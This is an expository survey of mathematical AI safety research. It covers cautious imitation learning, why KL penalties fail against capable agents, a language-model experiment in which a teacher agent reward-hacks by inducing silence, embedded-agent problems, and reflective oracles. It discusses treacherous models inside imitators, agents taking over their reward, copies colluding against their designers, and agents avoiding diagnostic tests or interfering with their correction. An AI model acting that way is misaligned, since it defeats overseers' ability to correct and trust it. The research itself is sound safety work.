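Pessimistic agents call on a mentor in new situations, but they still maximise reward whenever they act for themselves. Designers could instead drop the reward and have the agent do what a trusted person would do in its place. If that person would never release a poison, a faithful copy wouldn't either, and designers wouldn't have to specify what is wrong with poisoning people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and respond to six arguments that such imitators might.

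In practice, an imitation is never perfect, and its errors can compound. One mistake may lead the agent into a situation the person would never have got into, where it has no examples to follow.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the task keeps restarting, so the learner can practise. That assumption fails for someone who sells software by email, for example, because nobody can restart a relationship with a client. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop the assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where the agent learns from a human demonstrator while it works in a world that never resets.

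The agent gives a weight to each of many models of the demonstrator, and updates the weights using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. It then ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The agent takes each action a with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it:

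$$\pi^{i}(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\alpha}_h}\pi'(a\mid h)$$

Here Π^α is the set of plausible models after history h. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to send a client a discount offer or to wait, and has three models of its employer.

| Model | Weight | Probability of sending | Probability of waiting |
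|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest of the three | | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With α = 0.05, all three models are plausible. The assistant sends the offer 10 per cent of the time, waits 30 per cent of the time and asks 60 per cent of the time. With α = 0.2, the third model would need a weight of 0.2 to count as plausible, so the assistant ignores it. It now sends the offer half the time and asks only 20 per cent of the time. If the third model is the true one, the assistant sends the offer, without asking, five times as often as its employer would.

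The rule also limits the harm from deceptive models, such as those in the argument about malign priors. In the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presents it as a way to bound what a program with its own aims could achieve from inside the imitator. The agent won't take a harmful action on its own if any plausible model rules it out.

### How often it asks, and how much likelier bad events become

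The guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the models, with some prior weight w. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model then counts as plausible at every step. As long as it does, the agent is never more likely to take a given action by itself than the demonstrator would be to take it.

A rare action can become more likely than it would be under the demonstrator alone, because either the agent or the demonstrator can take it. If the third model is the true one and α = 0.05, the assistant sends the offer by itself 10 per cent of the time. It also asks 60 per cent of the time, and the employer then sends the offer in one case out of ten, which brings the total to 16 per cent. If the employer made every decision, the figure would be 10 per cent. In general, an agent that asks with probability θ multiplies the probability of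 any action by at most 1 + θ. These factors multiply from step to step, so the agent stays close to the demonstrator only if it asks less and less.

The bound on asking is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\ \le\ s,\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking falls to zero, although the agent may never stop asking altogether.

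For bad events, let p be the probability that some event happens within t steps if the demonstrator makes every decision. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens and the true model has stayed plausible throughout is at most

$$p\left(\frac{x}{\ln x-\ln\ln(1+x)}\right)^{3},\qquad x=\frac{(t^{2}s)^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}$$

This assumes that neither the world nor the demonstrator responds to an action differently depending on who chose it. As p approaches zero, so does the bound, and an event impossible under the demonstrator stays impossible. But the bound shrinks extremely slowly: with two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it falls below one only if p is less than about 10⁻²¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem therefore shows that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it doesn't give a usable figure for any realistic risk.

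In a simulation, the agent did far better than its bounds. It chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the employee who normally did this. A client would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help about 487 times on average, on about 4 per cent of requests, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit s for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

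Some dependence on w is hard to avoid. A commenter on Cohen's post imagined N models, one of them true, and an agent that has to ask about N times because most questions rule out only one false model. The commenter thought the prior weight of a true model of a human is probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which would make the number of questions absurdly large. Cohen replied that such cases are unrealistic, because a single observation can rule out many false models at once. If the agent first read a paragraph of text, he expected at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one to have predicted something else. He argued that if this early phase ever ends, what matters is the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the true model's. Christiano thought this ratio might itself be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also noted that running many models at every step takes far more computation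 than running one.

### Adding a reward and a penalty

An imitator can at best do about as well as its demonstrator. To get more, designers can have the agent maximise a reward but penalise it for departing from a base policy that they trust. Developers have trained many language models in this way. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in this notation is to maximise

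$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

Here b is the base policy, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how much evidence an observer watching the agent π should expect to get that it isn't following the base policy. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the base policy takes an action one time in 1,000 and the agent always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

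If the base policy is the trusted human, the agent is kept from actions the human would never take, because the penalty is infinite if the agent has any chance of taking one. The penalty protects less against actions the human takes only rarely. If the human does something one time in a trillion, an agent that always does it incurs a penalty of 27.6 nats, but an agent limited to 10 nats can still do it about 39 per cent of the time.

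Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Under a limit of 0.01, an agent could cause a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time, even if the human never would.

### Why the penalty can fail with a predicted human

Nobody has a human's policy as a program, so the base policy has to be a prediction of what the human would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the penalty may then give little protection against a capable agent.

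Part of the problem is that an agent can be close to the predictor, and the predictor close to the human, without the agent being close to the human. Suppose a human never takes some action and a predictor gives it a probability of 1/1,000. The predictor is very good, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats from the human to the predictor. An agent that copies the predictor exactly receives no penalty, yet its divergence from the human is infinite because it sometimes does what the human never does. An agent that always takes the action receives a penalty of only 6.9 nats.

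A good predictor should also give simple behaviours a noticeable probability in new situations. The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, which predicts the human's next action with a mixture ξ of all programs. For any program that has predicted the human well and any event E that has never happened, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the human will follow a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The human's past actions are no evidence against the longer program, because both programs have made the same predictions so far. The dogmatic prior uses the same construction, with a threat of hell in place of the sudden change in behaviour.

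When E happens, the mixture therefore expects the reward-maximising policy with a probability of at least 2 to the power −Δ, where Δ is the number of extra bits. An agent can adopt that policy at a cost of at most Δ bits for the rest of its life. The theorem states that there is a constant d such that, for any utility function U, any event E that has just happened for the first time after history h, and any value v below the best achievable one, some policy has a value above v and satisfies

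$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ <\ d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)\quad\text{bits}$$

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. A utility function that adds up rewards has a very short program, and so does a simple event. The last term is the program length needed to specify when to stop searching for a better policy. Choosing v so that v × ξ(h) is a simple number can make this term small, though it may mean accepting a slightly lower value.

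Suppose the total is 40 bits, or about 28 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is less than 0.00003 nats per action, so a penalty that looks strict at each step may not stop the agent. The agent can also imitate the base policy without penalty until something simple and new happens, and then switch.

More data about the human hardly improves the bound. How long the human acted matters only because the simplest events may already have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It grows this slowly because some very late moments have short descriptions, such as "step 10 to the power of 10 billion". *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* uses the same uncertainty about simple new events to make an agent hand over control.

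The theorem alone doesn't show that the resulting policy is harmful, so Cohen and colleagues also assume, informally, that the agent can find ways to take over its reward and that only unsafe strategies of this kind bring nearly maximal reward permanently. If so, an agent that maximises reward within a large enough budget must choose an unsafe strategy, even if the human whose behaviour it started from never would.

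### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a separate program scored how positive the reply's tone was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The base policy was Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write.

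The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a good setting. The agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never found such a strategy. They then gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and built its network so that it couldn't exceed the budget.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more of them. The agent with 20 nats used much of its budget at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards. The agent with 10 nats used almost its whole budget on the same strategy, with moderate success.

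Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher it preferred and how often.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral or the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral or the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat or 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

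Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same halved the average divergence per token. Yet empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with a budget of 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model's prediction of it, as the theory suggests. But this is a guess about human conversations. The experiment covers one task, with a reward that was easy to exploit, and six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had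 learned too little. It also doesn't test the step of the argument in which behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward.

### Staying close to a cautious imitation

The proposed repair replaces the ordinary prediction with a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it. If the true model of the human is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. The agent's penalty for each action is then at least as large as it would be if the human were the base policy, so any policy within a given limit of the cautious imitator is within the same limit of the human. If α is below δw, the true model is in the plausible set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

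In the discount offer example, suppose the third model is true and the agent wants to send the offer every time.

| Base policy | Probability of sending | Cost of always sending |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | 0.10 | 2.3 nats |
| Weighted average of the three models | 0.58 | 0.5 nats |
| Lowest probability of the three models | 0.10 | 2.3 nats |

The average makes the penalty for sending too low because it depends mostly on two wrong models. If the first model were true instead, the penalty computed from the cautious imitator would be 2.3 nats when it should be only 0.4.

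The models' predictions can also differ so much that every available action carries too large a penalty. The agent must then be allowed to take no action, and ideally it asks a human. Cohen and colleagues point to the earlier bound on how often the imitator asks, but they proved that bound for an agent that only imitates. An agent that also seeks reward may steer towards situations where the predictions differ, so it might ask more often.

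Nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently, so no experiment has tested it. Designers could instead train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.

Staying close to a human also limits what the agent can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. A person can recognise that someone has cured malaria without being able to imagine taking the steps that led to the cure. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this objection and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

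### What this means for trained language models

The result gives developers a reason not to treat a small divergence from a pretrained model as proof of safety. But it doesn't show that the penalty is useless, or that current models will fail in the way the theorem describes. A neural network is not Solomonoff induction, and most training applies the penalty to short episodes instead of a whole lifetime. Less reassuringly, a pretrained model predicts text by all kinds of people instead of one trusted human, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't be a copy of someone trustworthy.

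The paper stated in 2024 that all leading language models used such a penalty. Practice has since become more varied. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, omits the penalty because these models move far from their starting point anyway. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that other recent models also omit the penalty, although it was meant to prevent reward hacking.

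Experiments suggest that keeping the penalty does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a weak judge's scores and checked the results with a stronger judge. They found similar reward hacking at all four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger penalty suppressed the exploitation of a flawed grader, but mostly by preventing the model from learning. Its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The researchers got a better result by training the model under a task-specific prompt and penalising only changes in how it responded to a default prompt. This suppressed the exploitation and kept the gain in accuracy. Neither experiment tests the theorem, because a penalty can also fail by being too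 weak to counter the reward.

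## When the agent is part of the world it models

Nearly all the designs so far keep AIXI's boundary between agent and environment, so nothing outside can interfere with the agent's reasoning. But people and accidents can damage a real machine, and anyone with access can copy it, read its code or change it. An agent that can't represent these events may wreck its own hardware, or fail to foresee what someone will do after reading its program.

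AIXI also can't include itself in its hypotheses, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI isn't computable. The approximation AIXI*tl* has the same problem. If it considers programs of up to 100 bits, it does about 10³⁰ times as much computing at each step as any environment it can represent. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares divides the difficulty into a problem of induction, where the agent has to infer from its senses a universe that contains and computes it, and a problem of interaction, where it has to learn to achieve goals in that universe.

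### The anvil problem

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents Yudkowsky's objections and some new ones as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI. The worry is that a robot running AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer, because nothing in its model implies that this would stop it from thinking. Bensinger calls AIXI "Cartesian", after Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate. AIXI can learn that an anvil breaks cameras and motors. But its formula always assumes that it will go on choosing the best action for its history, so it can't represent a future in which its reasoning has gone wrong.

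AIXI's mixture contains programs that stop, and some researchers read these as predictions of death. Responding to a similar proposal, Bensinger argues that such a program needs a special rule that the agent's experience gives no reason to add. The rule "stop when the anvil lands" makes a program longer and so less probable, and nothing AIXI sees before the anvil lands can make up for that. Bensinger compares this to someone who keeps getting burned while making toast but wouldn't conclude that the next attempt might end the universe.

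I think this argument is weaker than it looks. A program that simulates the room and reads the signals in the camera cable needs no special rule. When the anvil cuts the cable, the program prints blank pictures and zero reward, which is as bad for AIXI as death. Whether programs like this have most of the weight depends on program lengths that nobody can compute.

The defender in the dialogue replies that AIXI can learn about its body from small injuries. Engineers could attach a scanner to its transistors and hold a magnet near one component, so that it sees its arm slow down. They could also lower its reward whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger raises three problems with this kind of guidance:

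1. The agent learns what its programmers think is dangerous, so it gets no warning of a danger they haven't thought of.
2. It may suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and jump to find out. To prevent this, the punishment it expects may have to be about as large as all the reward it could otherwise hope for.
3. It may notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and test the cliff edge once it is alone.

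One commenter pointed out that children would also die from such mistakes if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger agreed that a better architecture isn't enough by itself, and added that if AIXI eventually acquires a concept of death, "the criticism of AIXI I've been making is very wrong".

Another commenter imagined AIXI running on several synchronised machines in different places. It could learn that destroying one machine leaves it unable to see or act there, and infer what would happen if all of them were destroyed. It would learn less from watching a separate twin be destroyed, because its own percepts would continue.

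### Damage to the sensors and damage to the mind

A simple case shows where the defender's reply works. Suppose a robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gets a reward of 0.8 per step by working. It can also take a shortcut that gives a reward of 1 once but causes lasting damage. The damage may break the robot's reward receiver, which then reads 0 forever, or ruin the chip that chooses its actions, so that it acts at random and gets 0.2 per step.

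Assume that the robot has already learned from small accidents how its body works.

| What the shortcut damages | True value of the shortcut | AIXI's estimate | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward receiver | 0.01 | 0.01 | Keeps working |
| Chip that chooses actions | 0.208 | 0.802 | Takes the shortcut |

Working is worth 0.8. AIXI protects the receiver because it can predict that breaking it would change its percepts. But it ruins the chip for a gain of 0.002 because it assumes that it will still choose the best actions afterwards. An ignorant self-modifying agent makes the same mistake.

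Whether minor damage to the chip would correct the mistake depends on how the robot records its past. Suppose engineers briefly disturb the chip with a magnet, and the robot drops a box. If the robot records "drop" as its own action, it learns only that dropping boxes earns little reward, and nothing about magnets. It could instead recalculate what it would have chosen and compare that with the arm movement its camera recorded. It would then find that magnets turn the command "carry" into the movement "drop".

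A robot that keeps its records this way sees the disturbed chip as an environment that scrambles its commands. AIXI's mixture already contains such environments, as long as a program can do the scrambling. The robot could therefore learn to value the shortcut at 0.208 and avoid it without representing that the chip does its thinking.

This seems to answer the anvil problem for damage that engineers can demonstrate safely and that resembles the greater danger. Whether it works for upgrades is less clear. A real robot only approximates AIXI, and with more computing power it would recalculate its past choices differently, so it might mistake its own earlier errors for tampering.

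### Putting the agent's program inside the world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, but an outside device still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have. An operator upgrading the agent and an anvil falling on it are then both ways the environment can change the program.

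In the second stage the environment also runs the code. The agent no longer has separate actions, because everything it does is part of what the environment computes. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's memory at step t, u the utility function, and ρ the designers' best model of the universe. The value of a history of memory contents is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

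In this formula, the designers make the only choice when they pick the starting program π₁ with the highest value among all programs of up to l bits. In AIXI's formula, by contrast, the agent picks the best action at every step.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. With l = 10,000, the agent might start as a square of 100 by 100 cells. Utility is 1 at each step while one pattern inside the square, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best starting square may therefore have to detect and avoid gliders, although nothing in it needs to represent the utility function.

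Orseau and Ring's framework can express questions that AIXI's can't, such as where the agent ends and what it means for the agent to die. It also shows that an agent can protect itself without an explicit goal of survival. But it gives designers no method for finding the best program, and Orseau and Ring don't prove any guarantees about how that program would behave.

If the environment can read the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore be asymptotically optimal, meaning that it does as well as all others in the limit, in every environment of this kind. Thompson sampling does achieve asymptotic optimality when the environment responds only to actions.

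### Predicting actions and percepts together

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. They study a smaller change to AIXI. AIXI's mixture predicts percepts and takes the actions as given. Their variant, joint AIXI, uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. It then plans using the probability of the next percept given the history and the next action.

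Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this wouldn't work. The agent's choices are harder to compute than anything in the mixture, so the mixture may not contain a program that generates the sequence the agent sees.

Wyeth and Hutter formalize and prove part of this complaint. In their example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and its reward is the number it chose. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero. For AIXI's own mixture, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, because the environment that copies each action into the reward has a fixed prior weight.

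Rescaling the model's probabilities so that they add up to one removes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the rescaled model learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that never stops, whatever actions the agent takes. The original model therefore doesn't assign the probability missing from the correct reward to any other reward. An agent that interpreted this missing probability as the chance of death would, on such a sequence, repeatedly overestimate the chance that its experience was about to end.

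The theorem lets an adversary choose the bad sequence of actions, which must be uncomputable. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. They think the rescaled model is unlikely to be able to learn environments that involve chance, but they don't know. The anvil problem remains an informal argument.

### Beliefs about agents of equal power

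AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if its mixture includes the true environment. The mixture doesn't include environments that contain a second AIXI, so two interacting AIXIs may never learn to predict each other. The same applies to any overseer or rival as powerful as the agent.

Game theorists had already studied a version of this problem. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to the strategies the other agents actually use. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who have such beliefs and respond to them optimally in an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs that the other agents' strategies come from that set.

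*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose every strategy cooperates until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about such strategies is another strategy of the same kind. This stops being true if we add the strategy "copy the other player's last move" to the set. A player who reasons about a set of strategies usually needs a strategy more complex than any in the set.

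Their solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. This imaginary device answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T prints 1 greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if the probability equals p or if T might never print anything.

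An oracle can avoid the liar paradox by giving random answers. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, and then prints whichever the oracle calls less likely. If the oracle says "yes" with probability q, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q. Any q other than one half breaks the rule, so the oracle must say "yes" with probability one half.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. It writes a program that prints 1 with probability

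$$\tfrac12\big(V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})+1\big)$$

and asks whether this is above one half. If left is worth 0.7 and right 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must say "yes". If they are worth the same, the oracle may choose at random. The agent's policy is therefore itself a program that uses the oracle, and it belongs to the set of policies that the agent has beliefs about.

Leike and colleagues prove that this set contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can print guesses that approach the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the guesses are.

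Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. They show that purely Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game come to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Very short-sighted players with these beliefs end up choosing each side about half the time.

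Bayesian players who don't know the game may never explore enough to learn it. If the players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each player's policy is within a small margin ε of the best response approaches one in any computable game. The players don't need to know at the start that anyone else exists.

The main gain for safety is that an agent's beliefs can include an accurate model of an overseer or a copy as powerful as itself. The theorems don't guarantee a good outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting forever is also a Nash equilibrium, and Thompson sampling still explores enough to find any trap. The theorems also require every player to use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption except when an agent is predicting itself or, more speculatively, when the agents share a culture.

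### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy. It keeps a mixture of policies as well as a mixture of environments. It picks the best next action given its predictions of what it will do later, instead of planning its whole future. The analysis requires the agent's real policy to be in its mixture of policies, but Catt and colleagues didn't construct a mixture that contains it. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles.

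Self-AIXI still treats itself and its environment as independent. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine them into "universes", each of which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's mixture of universes is ρ, and its own actions count as evidence about which universe it is in. After history h and action a, the weight of a universe λ becomes

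$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value, calculated from the percepts that ρ predicts after each action. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would most want to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory instead evaluates an action only by its effects.

The two theories disagree when an agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent gives 80 per cent of its weight to a universe where the other player is a copy that always makes the same choice as the agent, and 20 per cent to one where the other player tosses a coin. In both universes, the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect,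 so its choice doesn't change their weights.

| Choice | If the other player is a copy | If the other player tosses a coin | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Defect | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 |

The agent cooperates, and would do so whenever it gave the copy more than about 43 per cent of the weight. A causal reasoner treats the other player's move as fixed and defects, because defecting gives a better result whatever that move is.

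Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their behaviour approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Under a universal prior, an agent always expects some similarity, because a program that describes two similar agents can be shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents. To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to whole universes. As an alternative, they prove the existence of a universal predictor that can model universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

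Cooperation between copies of an AI may help or harm people. If designers assign one copy to guard another, evidential reasoning might lead the two to cooperate against the designers without communicating.

Treating actions as evidence can also discourage useful checks. Suppose a robot has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and runs a diagnostic test 90 per cent of the time in universes where it is faulty and 10 per cent of the time in universes where it is not. By the formula above, choosing the test raises the probability of a fault to 50 per cent, and skipping it lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. Unless the test leads to a valuable enough repair, the robot prefers not to run it, even though the test causes no faults.

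### Earlier guarantees that depend on the boundary

Several positive results in earlier sections assume that the world can't affect the agent's reasoning, or that the agent can affect the world only through its actions.

| Earlier result | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI learns to predict the results of what it does | The world is computable | Worlds that contain another AIXI |
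| A realistic agent keeps its original goal | Only the agent's own choices change its program | Changes by operators, rivals or accidents |
| A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn to avoid the button | The agent can't damage the rule that obeys the button | A physical receiver that the robot can break |
| BoMAI eventually has no motive to influence the world outside its room | The agent affects the room only through the text it prints | Side effects of the computation on the computer itself |
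| A Golden Handcuffs agent never causes an unprecedented catastrophe before a mentor does | The agent causes a catastrophe only by an action it chooses | Harm from a stolen copy of its program |
| An imitator rarely makes unlikely disasters much likelier | The world responds the same way whoever chose the action | People who treat the agent differently because they know it is a machine |

Researchers would have to prove each of these results again for an agent inside its world. Reflective oracles already provide a substitute for the first, if the other agents use the same oracle. They help less with the rest, because a reflective version of AIXI still assumes that nothing disturbs its reasoning. This version also has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

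The negative results are more robust. For example, the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards still holds when the agent is part of its world, because the possible worlds still include ones that never affect its program.

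## Whether theorems about AIXI apply to systems that are built

Most of the results share other simplifications besides the boundary between agent and world. They tend to assume that the agent maximises a known reward signal or utility function, that the true environment is among its hypotheses, that it plans ahead explicitly, and that it has unlimited computing power. None of these assumptions is exactly true of the systems that companies now train, so few of the theorems apply directly to those systems. Researchers who work on AIXI think the assumptions are close enough to be informative, or will become so as systems improve. Their critics think AIXI solves a different problem from the one that trained systems solve.

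### How well the assumptions fit

AIXI receives a reward at every step. A language model is rewarded mostly during training, when a program or another model scores its output and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The language model may never observe these scores, and its output is usually not scored after training.

Nobody can check whether a network's hypotheses include the true environment, because the network has no explicit list of hypotheses. It is also unclear how much trained systems plan. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as a recipe for adding explicit planning to a universal predictor. They leave open how closely the software that turns language models into agents follows this recipe, and to what extent reinforcement learning teaches models to do such planning internally.

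Limited computing power matters more for some results than for others. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards covers every policy, including those that need little computation. But the guarantee that a realistic agent keeps its original goal can fail badly if the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, acknowledge a significant gap between AIXI theory and current practice, which they compare to the gap between thermodynamics and instructions for building an engine.

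### The case for transfer

Cole Wyeth argues in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that AIXI describes modern systems at about the right level of detail. AIXI theorists picture an agent that pursues a goal using a predictive model whose workings nobody can read. A pretrained language model is much like that predictive model. Its developers can see the probability it gives each possible next word, but interpretability methods only partly explain how it computes those probabilities. Developers then use rewards to train it further through reinforcement learning.

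Wyeth thinks some rival approaches assume too much access. For example, researchers who draw a causal diagram of the agent's situation can easily assume that the agent sees the world the same way. But he concedes that AIXI theory may also assume too much access, because reinforcement learning produces a policy without exposing any plan. He also warns that his career gives him a reason to judge AIXI theory favourably.

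Wyeth (2026) argues in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* that AI systems are likely to become more like AIXI. A model can do well on very short tasks with rules of thumb, but as developers train models on longer and more varied tasks, the training increasingly favours models that explore and plan to get reward, as AIXI does. Wyeth knows of no method for building superintelligence that avoids this kind of training.

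Wyeth also argues that people can't rely on correcting such an agent later. Designers can't write down what a particular person wants because it is too complicated, so the agent has to learn it by interacting with people. To learn it, the agent must already be competent, and a competent agent can interfere with the training that was supposed to correct it. The argument is informal, and Wyeth leaves it to future research to express this conflict between competence and safety as an equation.

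In July 2026 Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar announced AIXI Labs, a research organisation partly funded by the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. It plans to study risks and safeguards mathematically in variants of AIXI, then adapt the most promising safeguards to language-model agents and test them. Cohen's cautious agents are the main inspiration. The founders think success is plausible only if superintelligence arrives somewhat later than they fear and alignment turns out to be easy. They also want to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence is dangerous, which they could do even if the safeguards didn't work.

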